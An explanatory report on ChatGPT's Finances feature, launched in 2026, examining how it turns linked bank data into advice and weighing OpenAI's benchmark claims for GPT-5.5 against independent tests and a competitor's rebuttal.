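# GPT-5.5 and the quality of ChatGPT's personalized financial advice

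## What did OpenAI launch, and what did it say about GPT-5.5?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It runs on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a user types. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI launched Finances in the United States, a part of ChatGPT that connects to a user's bank, card, loan and investment accounts and answers questions using their data. OpenAI said that its newest model, GPT-5.5, had made ChatGPT better at answering personal finance questions. The model had begun to reach ChatGPT users on 23 April, according to *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026), the Urdu edition of OpenAI's release notes.

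OpenAI reported in its launch post, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial goals. With the launch, ChatGPT could look at users' financial accounts directly, whereas before it had relied on what they told it.

### What users could connect and ask

At first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use Finances, on the web and on iPhones. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* reported that the plan cost $200 a month. Users open Finances from the sidebar and sign in to each bank or broker through Plaid, a service that connects apps to account data at more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot see full account numbers, move money, pay bills or place trades, so users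 have to act on any recommendations themselves. Users can also supply facts that no bank holds, such as a loan from their parents, and ChatGPT can save these as financial memories for later conversations about money. Users can disconnect an account at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added its own Plaid connection the day before OpenAI's launch, The Next Web reported. Anthropic offers similar account connections for its chatbot Claude.

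PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* listed six kinds of question suggested in the launch material: goal planning, travel spending, spending insights, scenario planning, investment risks and subscriptions. These vary widely in difficulty. One sample question asked what the user's last holiday had really cost, and another asked for a plan to buy a house in five years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026) gave the example of checking a portfolio for risky stocks. OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, suggests asking about duplicate payments and how much cash to keep in a checking account.

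Anyone with the user's bank statement can check whether ChatGPT found a duplicate payment. But two competent planners might disagree about how much cash the user should keep, because that depends on the user's job security, upcoming expenses and tolerance for risk. We therefore can't infer much about the quality of ChatGPT's advice from good results on factual questions.

### Two claims in one announcement

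OpenAI describes the model in one sentence of the launch post, writing that recent advances in GPT-5.5 have made ChatGPT "stronger at reasoning through the complex, context-dependent questions" that come up when people manage their money. OpenAI then writes that when users connect their accounts, ChatGPT can combine that reasoning with their actual finances and stated goals to help with big decisions "in a way that feels more personal and complete". Later in the post, OpenAI drops the word "feels" and describes the guidance as more personal and complete.

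Either the claim about reasoning or the claim about account data could be true without the other. A model might reason no better than its predecessor and still give more useful answers because it has the user's credit card balance. Or it might reason much better and still give wrong answers because the account data are incomplete. The claims also need different tests. To test the claim about reasoning, a tester gives an older and a newer model the same question and facts and compares their answers. To test the claim about data, the tester compares one model's answers with and without the account data.

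A grounded answer draws on the user's own account data as well as general knowledge. A test is connected if ChatGPT could read the tester's real accounts, and unconnected if it saw only what the tester typed. Unconnected tests can provide some evidence of how well the model reasons, but they cannot show how it performs when it has to find the relevant facts in months of real transactions.

OpenAI used "stronger" to compare GPT-5.5 with its own earlier models on an internal benchmark, where GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100. The launch post does not compare GPT-5.5 with human advisers.

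GPT-5.5 Thinking was the default model for Finances at launch. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes two other versions, Instant, which gave quick answers to everyday questions, and Pro, the most capable, which shares its name with a subscription plan. GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than Thinking on OpenAI's benchmark. It is unclear how much that helped Finances users, because OpenAI listed apps and memory among the features that did not work with the Pro model, and the controls for Finances are in the Apps settings.

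### OpenAI's own example

To illustrate the claim about data, OpenAI showed two ChatGPT answers to a request for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT gave general tips, such as cancelling unused subscriptions and setting up an automatic transfer on payday. With access, it listed the user's spending by category from 1 February to 9 May, proposed a limit or target for most categories, and estimated total savings of about $705 a month.

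The grounded answer is plainly the more personal of the two. Its arithmetic, however, does not hold up. The spending figures cover 98 days, or a little over three months. Converted to monthly averages, they leave much less room for savings than the plan lists:

| Category | Average monthly spending | Plan's monthly limit | Saving from that limit | Saving the plan lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
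| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $667 | $543–$652 | $15–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | none; cancel one or two | $30 (plan's figure) | $30 |
| Total | | | $236–$345 | $705 |

So the limits would save roughly a third to a half of the savings promised in the plan. Uneven spending could close part of the gap, since a cap saves the most in expensive months, but the answer includes no month-by-month figures to support this. The listed cuts alone would not cover the plan's first step, a $500 transfer to savings every month.

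This is a single example from a marketing page, so it can't show how often Finances makes such mistakes, and OpenAI does not name the model that produced it. But OpenAI chose this example, and it shows that an answer can use the right accounts, look precise and still be off by a factor of two or more.

### What it means that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary

OpenAI said from the start that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice". On its help page, OpenAI adds that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker, tax preparer or law firm. It says the responses are for information and planning only, and that users are responsible for their own decisions.

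A fiduciary is someone legally required to put a client's interests ahead of their own. In the United States, this duty applies to registered investment advisers, who register with the federal securities regulator or a state to give investment advice for pay. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and their regulator can discipline them if they break the rules. The Next Web described the duty as one that human financial advisers have in general, which is slightly too broad because brokers work under a separate standard. For help with a household budget or a house purchase, the right professional is often a certified financial planner (CFP), a US adviser who has met the CFP Board's examination, experience and ethics requirements.

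ChatGPT has no legal duties to its users, so someone who gets bad or slanted advice has no adviser to hold to a duty of loyalty. Legal duties don't determine whether advice is right, though, and registered advisers can also be wrong. Slanted advice is a reasonable concern because ChatGPT carries advertising, as The Next Web pointed out, and OpenAI wants users to be able to apply for a recommended credit card without leaving the chat, with the help of the financial software company Intuit.

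The Next Web also objected that the product's design makes it feel like professional advice despite the disclaimer. That seems right, since the savings plan in OpenAI's example opens with the plan ChatGPT would use itself and then gives dollar limits for most categories. Most readers would call that advice, whatever its legal status.

### The rollout, and the models since May

OpenAI brought Finances to the cheaper Plus plan, and to Android phones, on 26 June, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 21 September it let Plus and Pro users connect a credit report and score from the credit bureau Experian, and on 2 October it began opening Finances to the Free plan and to Go, its low-cost plan. The help page now also describes Tax Checkup, which estimates what a user will owe or get back for the 2026 tax year and suggests deductions to look into. The release notes up to 2 December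 contain no entry for Tax Checkup, so its launch date is unclear.

OpenAI has not disclosed which model answers Finances questions today. GPT-5.5 Thinking was the default in May, but the models in ordinary ChatGPT conversations have changed several times since. On 6 August, OpenAI announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users and said that a lighter model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would become the default for Free and Go users that week. GPT-6 followed on 7 October. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of OpenAI's announcements, GPT-6.2 began reaching paid plans on 23 November. OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent about which model Free and Go users have. The October announcement gave them GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a page from late November, lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

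None of these announcements covers Finances, and the Finances help page doesn't name a model. The closest hint is in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, which says older models "may still route requests automatically" for personal finance features. This suggests that ChatGPT has sometimes sent questions about money to a particular model regardless of which one the user selected. But OpenAI doesn't say which model, and the page is for business and university customers, whose plans OpenAI doesn't list for Finances.

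If Finances uses the same models as the rest of ChatGPT, paying users probably now get GPT-6.2 and free users a version of Luna. In September, OpenAI also stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to the slower reasoning mode. Unless Finances overrides the setting, someone who leaves ChatGPT on Instant might therefore get a quick answer to a question that GPT-5.5 Thinking would have handled by default in May.

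All this limits what a user in December 2026 can learn from a test of GPT-5.5. A new model can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks, and OpenAI warned that outputs might differ when old conversations moved to GPT-5.5. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and again on 24 June. It said the second update was meant to give better answers to people who were asking for advice or making a decision. Two tests of "GPT-5.5" run a month apart may therefore have used noticeably different models.

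For paying users, the change is probably an improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, as Releasebot reproduced them, GPT-6.2 followed instructions on especially hard prompts 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. At the lowest reasoning setting tested, it scored 65% on expert-level tasks, up from 52%. However, these figures don't measure performance on personal finance, and a better model cannot recover a transaction that the bank never sent. Free users have less reason for confidence, because OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and no published results compare it with GPT-5.5 Thinking on questions about money.

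## How does ChatGPT turn account data into advice?

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how much she can afford to save each month. She takes home $5,500, pays $1,500 in rent from her checking account, and puts her other spending, about $3,000 a month, on a credit card she pays off in full. The right answer is about $1,000. To work this out, ChatGPT needs complete records from her bank and card issuer, sensible labels on her transactions, correct arithmetic, and some knowledge of her plans, and a fault in any of these can change the answer.

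### Connecting the accounts

Before ChatGPT can see a user's account data, she has to sign in to her bank through Plaid and choose which accounts to share. Plaid maintains the links to the banks, so OpenAI doesn't have to build one for each. It passes on her balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, meaning what she owes on cards and loans. Credit reports come from Experian through a separate connection.

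The access is read-only, although OpenAI notes that some third-party apps inside ChatGPT can place trades through connections of their own.

Some banks are unavailable, either because Plaid doesn't support them or because they don't supply the data that Finances needs. Partial connections are harder to spot because an account can connect successfully and still send only a balance, without the full transaction history, investment holdings, loan details, due dates or annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan or card balance. According to Plaid's developer reference page *Liabilities*, not all card issuers provide APRs. Without them, ChatGPT can't determine from the account data which of two card debts costs more to carry.

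Even complete account data can give a misleading picture of a borrower's monthly student loan payments. Some loan companies set one minimum payment across all of a borrower's loans, and Plaid repeats that amount on each loan. Software that added up the payments on three loans with a shared minimum of $200 would get $600 a month. Payments can also appear too low, because loans at Firstmark and Navient show a minimum payment of $0 for borrowers who pay automatically. OpenAI hasn't said how Finances handles these cases.

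### Syncing the data

The first sync usually takes a few minutes but occasionally takes several hours. The amount of history it retrieves depends on both the bank and the app. According to Plaid's *Troubleshooting Transactions*, Plaid asks a bank for 90 days unless the app requests more, and Capital One never provides more than 90. Apps can request up to 730 days, and Plaid's *Transactions* recommends at least 180 for finding recurring payments. OpenAI's help page doesn't state how many days ChatGPT requests. OpenAI's launch example covered 98 days of spending, which suggests that ChatGPT may request more than the default, although a marketing example may not come from a real account.

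A short history matters for our user's question because it can miss bills that come once a year. If she pays $1,200 for car insurance in January and connects her bank in May with 90 days of history, the data ChatGPT receives won't include that payment. Her monthly spending then looks $100 too low, and the savings figure is $100 too high. The gap closes slowly as history builds up while the account stays connected.

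Plaid typically checks for new transactions one to four times a day and refreshes loan and card details about once a day. If a bank's connection fails, Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync. The Finances page displays the time of that sync, so users can check how old a balance is. Plaid tells developers that missing or incorrect data often produce no error code, so users may get no other warning.

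Most card purchases appear first as a pending transaction and then as a posted one when the money moves, usually within one to five business days. Plaid's *Transaction states* explains that Plaid sends the posted transaction as a new entry and tells the app to remove the pending one. An app that doesn't remove the pending entry counts the purchase twice.

The two versions can also differ in amount, for instance when a restaurant adds the tip afterwards. Some pending charges never become purchases, such as the temporary holds that hotels, gas stations and car rental companies often place on a card. If our user asks her question while a hotel hold is pending, ChatGPT might count money that she never spends.

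These artefacts complicate even seemingly simple questions, such as whether a user has made any duplicate payments. Two identical entries might mean that a shop charged her twice, that she linked the same account twice, or that the software failed to remove a pending entry. She should ask for a refund only in the first case.

### Sorting transactions into categories

A bank record usually contains a date, an amount and a terse description. *Universal Transaction Categorization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a post by Plaid engineers, gives the example "ctlpquality inn debit hold", which is a vending machine purchase at a Quality Inn. Software has to decode thousands of entries like this before it can calculate how much a user spends on food or travel.

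OpenAI says that ChatGPT categorizes the data after syncing, but doesn't say whether it uses Plaid's categories, its own or a mixture. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), presented Plaid's transaction model as part of what makes the ChatGPT feature possible. Plaid's published accuracy figures are therefore the best available guide to this step, but they don't directly measure what Finances users see.

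Yao and colleagues describe how Plaid built its current system. Engineers defined about 130 categories and used language models to label roughly a million transactions. One model identified details such as the merchant and payment type, searching the web for unfamiliar names, and another chose the category. The engineers refined the instructions until the AI labels agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time. They then used the labelled transactions to train a smaller model, which handles everyday categorization.

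Plaid reports large improvements from this work, but mostly without saying how accurate the categories were to begin with:

- Plaid (2025) announced up to 10% higher accuracy on broad categories and 20% on detailed ones.
- Yao and colleagues reported gains of up to 13% and 23% for the model that followed. On key categories including credit card payments and wages, they found gains of 10–30% in F1, a score that reflects both how many of the model's labels are right and how many of the true cases it finds.
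- Chetlapalli and Yao (2026), in *Building a transaction foundation model to power intelligent finance*, reported that income classification had improved by 48%, loan payment detection by 14% and bank fee classification by 22%.

Income is one of the two numbers that our user's answer depends on most, and Plaid's 48% improvement in income accuracy may mean that the old model often got income wrong. If accuracy rose by 48% relative to its old level, the old model was right at most about 68% of the time, because a higher rate would put the new model above 100%. If Plaid means 48 percentage points, the maximum is 52%. The old model could have been good only if Plaid means 48% fewer errors.

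Plaid advertises on its product page that it categorizes more than 90% of transactions correctly. At exactly 90%, a user with 80 transactions a month would have eight in the wrong category. A $3,000 card payment filed under spending would make the savings figure badly wrong, though a coffee filed under groceries wouldn't affect it. Plaid gives each category a confidence level, from "very high" (more than 98% confident) down to "low", so an app could flag the doubtful ones for the user to check. OpenAI doesn't say whether Finances does this.

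Better categorization also can't recover details the bank never recorded. If our user buys groceries and a coat in one trip to Target, the bank records one merchant and one total, and Plaid's system assigns each transaction to exactly one category.

### One card payment, counted twice

Our user's card account lists $3,000 of purchases. When she pays the bill, the payment creates two more entries, one for $3,000 leaving her checking account and one for $3,000 arriving on the card. Monarch, which makes a budgeting app, tells its users to expect both. The payment only moves money between her own accounts, so the software should treat it as a transfer and count only the purchases as spending. If it counts the payment as spending too, it will show that she spent $6,000 instead of $3,000.

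OpenAI names credit card payments as one reason why a spending breakdown may look wrong. The problem is common in budgeting software. Quicken warns of it with a similar example, as does Rocket Money's *Working with credit card payments & transfers*. Here is what different treatments of the payment do to our user's finances on paper:

| Treatment of the $3,000 payment | Monthly income | Monthly spending | Left to save | Three months' expenses |
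|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (correct) | $5,500 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $13,500 |
| Spending | $5,500 | $7,500 | −$2,000 | $22,500 |
| Spending in checking, income on the card | $8,500 | $7,500 | $1,000 | $22,500 |
| Transfer, but she never connected the card | $5,500 | $1,500 | $4,000 | $4,500 |

A model given the second row and asked how much she can save will reasonably answer that she can't save anything. It might recommend that she cut her spending by $2,000 a month, or pause her retirement contributions until she has. If it recommends an emergency fund of three months' expenses, the target will be $9,000 too high. Every step of the reasoning could be sound, and a more capable model would reach the same conclusion from the same totals.

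In the third row, the software also counts the money arriving on the card as income, an error that NerdWallet's *How do I change transaction categories* describes as an occasional fault in its own app. The two errors cancel out, so the savings figure is correct by luck. But ChatGPT would still get the emergency fund wrong and overestimate the rent or mortgage she could afford.

The case in the last row is probably the most dangerous. If she hasn't connected the card, the payment is the only record of her purchases, and treating it as a transfer leaves them out of her spending. ChatGPT might then tell her to save $4,000 a month, and she wouldn't have enough left to pay her card bill. So no fixed rule for card payments works for everyone, and the software has to check whether its data already includes the purchases.

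OpenAI warns that transfers and reimbursements can cause similar problems. If our user moves $500 into savings every month and the software counts it as spending, it will overstate her spending by $500 a month. If she pays $400 for a group dinner and her friends send back $300, the breakdown may still show $400 even though she only spent $100.

### Adding what the user has said

Financial memories give ChatGPT facts that the bank doesn't have. The examples on OpenAI's help page include a user who splits the rent with a partner and one who wants to keep a minimum amount in checking. Either fact could change the answer to our user's question. If her partner pays her back half the rent in cash, which her accounts wouldn't show, she can save $1,750 a month instead of $1,000.

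Users can also describe accounts that Plaid can't reach, such as a private loan or a property. ChatGPT stores these descriptions as memories, which can become outdated because no bank updates them. A user who told ChatGPT in May that she owed her parents $6,000 may owe $4,000 by December. Unless she mentions the repayments, or ChatGPT recognizes them among her transactions, it may still use the old figure in its advice. Users can view and delete their financial memories on the Finances page, and it makes sense to do so after a change of job, home or plans.

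### Reasoning over the data and checking the answer

The model then has to decide which records bear on the question, do the arithmetic and turn the result into a recommendation. OpenAI's launch post sets a sensible standard for a helpful response, which should account for income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing, and be clear about uncertainty, assumptions and missing information. The post doesn't explain how ChatGPT selects transactions from a long history, or whether it uses a calculator or program to add them up. Without such a tool, a language model can make mistakes in long calculations.

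ChatGPT can make errors when it turns account data into advice, even if the data are perfect. In OpenAI's own savings example, the proposed limits didn't produce the promised savings, and neither a bank nor a categorization system caused the shortfall.

Good reasoning can also catch bad data. If our user really overspent by $2,000 a month, her balances would fall by about that much or her debts would grow. But her checking balance rises by $1,000. A careful human planner would notice the conflict, look for the cause, and find two payments of exactly $3,000. ChatGPT has the balances and transactions needed for the same check, but OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT does it routinely.

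Users can do some of the checking themselves. ChatGPT may cite the account data behind an answer, and users can ask it which transactions it included. If our user finds the $3,000 payment in the list, she can tell ChatGPT that it was a transfer, ask it to redo the calculation, and have it remember the correction for future conversations. She can also compare the total with her card statement to see whether it is plausible.

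This works only if she suspects a mistake. A user who sees $7,500 of spending against $5,500 of income will probably look closer, but a missing insurance bill leaves no odd number to notice. Citations can't help much there, because they point only to data that ChatGPT used, and it never received the bill.

### Three sources of error

Wrong answers about money can therefore come from three places, and each calls for a different remedy.

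**Wrong or missing data** includes short histories, stale balances, missing APRs and the double-counted payment. Better bank connections, better categorization and users' corrections reduce these errors. A new GPT model helps only when it detects an inconsistency. Tests without connected accounts can't detect these errors because the tester supplies the facts.

**Wrong reasoning or arithmetic** means ChatGPT had the facts it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. This is the part GPT-5.5 was supposed to improve. Unconnected tests can measure these errors if they include all the relevant facts.

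**Some facts aren't in any account**, including goals, family obligations, job security and the reasons behind a purchase. In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, Eric Hal Schwartz tested the feature with real accounts and asked what had changed in his spending that month. ChatGPT pointed to a few large purchases at new locations and asked whether he wanted more information on them. When he replied that they were gifts, it treated them as one-off costs and concluded that his everyday spending had stayed fairly steady. Schwartz didn't name the model or report checking the figures against his statements, so the test can't establish that they were right. But it does show that a user's explanation can change what a transaction means. To get such cases right, ChatGPT has to ask a useful question, or the user has to volunteer the answer.

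## What is the evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at personal finance?

The main evidence is a personal finance benchmark that OpenAI built, ran and reported itself. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals, who graded ChatGPT on tasks the company calls challenging. The score, out of 100, combines weighted grades for the quality and accuracy of the responses.

How much of an improvement GPT-5.5 Thinking's 79 represents depends on the earlier models, whose scores OpenAI showed in a chart. PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now* (2026) lists all five results:

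| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking (default in Finances at launch) | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 59.4 |

### A gain of 2.4 points

The fairest test of OpenAI's claim is to compare GPT-5.5 Thinking with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous reasoning model, which shows a gain of 2.4 points. That is reasonable progress for the roughly seven weeks between the two releases, but few users would notice it in the answers they get.

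On this benchmark, the choice of GPT-5.5 version mattered much more than the upgrade from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 13.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, almost six times the gain over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro added another 3.5 points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Pro as the same underlying model with more computation running in parallel, so giving GPT-5.5 more computing power helped more than replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5.

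The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* made the improvement look larger by comparing the 79 with the 59.4 of "the older GPT-5.3 Instant", a gap of 19.6 points. The comparison is reasonable for someone who had been asking ChatGPT's default model about money, since GPT-5.3 Instant was the default until 5 May. But that person could have gained 17.2 of those points by switching to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

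We also can't tell whether the 2.4-point lead is due to chance, because OpenAI gives neither a margin of error nor the number of tasks. Suppose the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. With 100 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 2 points, so a 2.4-point lead could easily be chance. The standard error would fall to about 0.6 points with 1,000 tasks, and the same lead would be unlikely to be chance.

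### What OpenAI left out

The launch post contains no sample task from the benchmark. A task might be a well-defined problem with all the facts supplied, or a vague question about a year of messy transactions, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

It is also unclear whether the models could read connected accounts. OpenAI writes that the professionals helped "evaluate this experience", which might mean they tested Finances itself, but they could also have graded answers to typed questions. Either way, OpenAI doesn't report scores for the same model with and without account data, so the benchmark provides no evidence for the claim that connecting accounts makes the guidance more complete.

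Agreement between the graders matters because experts often differ about financial advice. If one planner scores an answer 70 and another scores it 85, a small difference between models could come from who graded which answers. Evaluators usually address this by having several people grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, then reporting how closely the graders agree. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

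It doesn't give a score for human advisers either, so we can't tell whether 79 is better or worse than experienced planners would get on the same tasks.

Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to include something a grader is looking for. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench, its test of health answers, by deducting about 3 points for every 500 extra characters. An extra 400 characters, roughly a short paragraph, lowers the score by about 2.4 points. In the system card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score of five models, at 64.2, but the lowest after the correction, at 50.9. The effect may be smaller in finance, but OpenAI doesn't mention any correction for length in its finance benchmark.

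### How a composite can hide errors

It's tempting to read 79 out of 100 as "right 79% of the time". But the score mixes accuracy with quality, and OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the two separate grades. Here is what could lie behind the gain if quality counted for 60% and accuracy for 40%. The weights and the separate grades are invented, and only the composites are OpenAI's:

| Model | Quality | Accuracy | Composite |
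|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 75 | 79 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, if it became more accurate | 75 | 85 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, if it became less accurate | 85 | 70 | 79.0 |

If accuracy means the percentage of answers without a factual error, the last model makes mistakes in 30% of its answers and the one above it in 15%, but both score 79. The last model also makes more mistakes than its predecessor, yet OpenAI could still truthfully report a higher score. There's no sign that GPT-5.5 became less accurate, but the composite score can't rule it out.

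Even a separate accuracy grade wouldn't show how much harm the errors do. Telling the user with the double-counted card payment to cut her spending by $2,000 a month would be bad advice, even if the answer was clear, well organised and sympathetic, and got most of its facts right.

Vals AI, a company that independently tests AI models, addresses this problem in *Finance Agent*, its test of financial research. The test marks certain facts or numbers in each question as dealbreakers, and an answer that gets any of them wrong scores zero, however good the rest is. If OpenAI graded its tasks this way, the score would be much closer to how often a user can act on the answer, which is what she needs to know.

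### Does GPT-5.5 make fewer factual errors?

OpenAI has published error figures for GPT-5.5, but not for household finance alone. For the system card, OpenAI tested the model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but the share of responses with at least one error fell by only 3%. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

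The error rate per claim can fall while the share of responses containing an error stays the same. If a response contains 10 claims and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of such responses will contain an error. If the chance falls to 3.1% but the number of claims rises to 13, the share is still about a third. A savings plan contains many figures that depend on each other, so the error rate per response is probably the better guide to whether the plan works. However, the reported error rates come from conversations in which earlier models had already made mistakes, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.5 makes mistakes in ordinary use.

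The most relevant figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, a different version of the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements the model made up) than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. This is a large improvement if it holds for finance, but OpenAI doesn't break the result down by subject or give the starting rate. A fall from 20 false claims in 100 to about 10 would matter far more to users than a fall from 2 to 1.

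AA-Omniscience, a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts and whether they guess when they can't. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. But it came third on the test's main index, which penalises confident wrong answers, because it guessed too often.

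Guessing remains a problem in OpenAI's newer models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

AA-Omniscience covers general knowledge, and ChatGPT can often look up a tax limit or read a balance instead of recalling it. But a model that tends to guess could still do harm in Finances. If a user asks which of two card debts costs more and an APR is missing, the model might just pick one.

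### Tests of professional work

Three other tests compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on finance-related work. The first two results below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 登場* (2026), the Chinese edition of the launch announcement, and the third comes from Vals AI's *TaxEval*.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Researches company filings | 56.0% | 60.0% |
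| GDPval | Produces work in 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| TaxEval | Answers tax questions | 74.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead on all three, which makes it more believable that its 2.4-point gain on OpenAI's own benchmark reflects some real improvement. The gains on these three are also small.

FinanceAgent tests the work of a financial analyst rather than personal finance, but readers could easily take the 60% for a personal finance score because SiliconANGLE cited it in its report on the Finances launch. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* describes 537 questions that an entry-level analyst might handle, such as how much Netflix's share repurchases changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The model gets search tools and has to find the answer in public filings. Vals AI scores models on 337 of the questions, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to about 13 more correct answers.

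Some of these skills carry over to household finance, where ChatGPT also has to find the right figures in a long set of records and calculate with them. But a household's records may be missing an entire credit card, whereas a company's accounts are public and audited. The best advice depends on what the person wants, while the analyst's question has a single right answer. A model can also do well on FinanceAgent without asking the user a question.

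GDPval measures the share of tasks on which a model's work matches or beats that of professionals, according to The Decoder's coverage of GPT-5.4. The tasks are well specified, which questions about money often aren't, and the announcement doesn't give separate results for the occupations closest to financial planning. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, lower than the standard GPT-5.5, but did better on the personal finance benchmark. Evidently, a model can be better at professional work in general without being better at personal finance, and vice versa. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* noted that the GDPval lead over GPT-5.4 was slight and that a reliable assessment would need independent tests.

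Newer OpenAI models have improved little on financial research. As of 29 October 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8% on the harder second version of Finance Agent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5%. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4%. These results predate GPT-6.2.

Results on the same tests are somewhat reassuring about the cheaper Luna models that OpenAI gives free users. GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.5 on both Finance Agent (55.0%) and TaxEval (76.2%). But GPT-6 Luna scored only 49.9% on Finance Agent, so it matters which one a free user gets. Neither test involves a household budget, but both allow a direct comparison with GPT-5.5 on financial questions.

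### Independent tests on tax and household money

TaxEval is more relevant to personal finance than questions about company filings, because people ask ChatGPT about their taxes. Vals AI developed more than 1,500 questions with financial and tax experts, keeps 1,223 of them secret for scoring, and uses another AI model to grade the answers and the reasoning.

GPT-5.5 scored one percentage point higher than GPT-5.4 on TaxEval, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size on 1,223 questions. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, even though it isn't a reasoning model. Either models barely improved at tax questions in a year and a half, or the test can no longer detect the progress. Vals AI takes the second view and has stopped running TaxEval on new models because scores have levelled off, with the best model at 80.4%.

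One of the published examples suggests another reason why scores have stalled well short of 100%. A married taxpayer with $300,000 of other income in 2023 receives $20,000 in taxable interest and makes a $40,000 profit on an artwork, and the model has to calculate the tax on this investment income. The answer key gives $18,280, based on taxing the art profit at 28%. But 28% is the maximum federal rate on collectibles, and this couple is in the 24% bracket, so they would pay 24% on the profit. With the 3.8% tax on investment income, the total is $16,680. A model that applied the rule correctly would therefore seem to lose the mark. This is just one question, but if many others have the same problem, no model could get close to full marks, and small differences between models would mean even less.

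Vals AI also runs a test much closer to what Finances does. Its Financial Coaching Bench tests whether AI models can "coach a household through a real financial problem". In November 2026 the top three models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. None were from OpenAI, so its newer models don't appear to have an advantage in this kind of advice. The ranking alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4.

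### Origin's reply

Within about a week of the launch, Origin, a personal finance app with its own AI adviser, responded with *ChatGPT Scored 82.5 on Its Own Personal Finance Benchmark*. Origin accused OpenAI of "grading your own homework" and offered a different comparison, based on sample questions for the certified financial planner (CFP) exam. Origin's adviser got 98.3% on 6,000 questions, GPT-5 got 93.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.1%. Origin put the average for human planners at about 79.5%, without giving a source.

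Origin is right that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's 82.5, and that a company can design a benchmark around what its model does well. But Origin competes with ChatGPT for the same customers, and the article ends with an offer to try Origin's app for $1. Origin also ran its own test and reported that it won.

The models answered sample questions, although Origin's headline refers to the "actual CFP exam". Origin reports that results stayed between 95% and 97% over multiple runs, a range that doesn't include 98.3%. If a typical run is around 96%, Origin's lead over GPT-5 is about two points, not four and a half.

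More importantly, Origin tested GPT-5, not GPT-5.5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time Finances launched. We therefore can't tell from the test how Origin's adviser compares with the model that Finances users got, or whether GPT-5.5 is an improvement. Origin also compares 93.8% with 82.5, but we can't conclude much from the gap because the first is a percentage of correct answers and the second is a composite grade.

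The result suggests that OpenAI's models had already learned most of the exam material by 2025. GPT-5.5 could score at most 6.2 points higher, so the exam is a poor test of recent progress.

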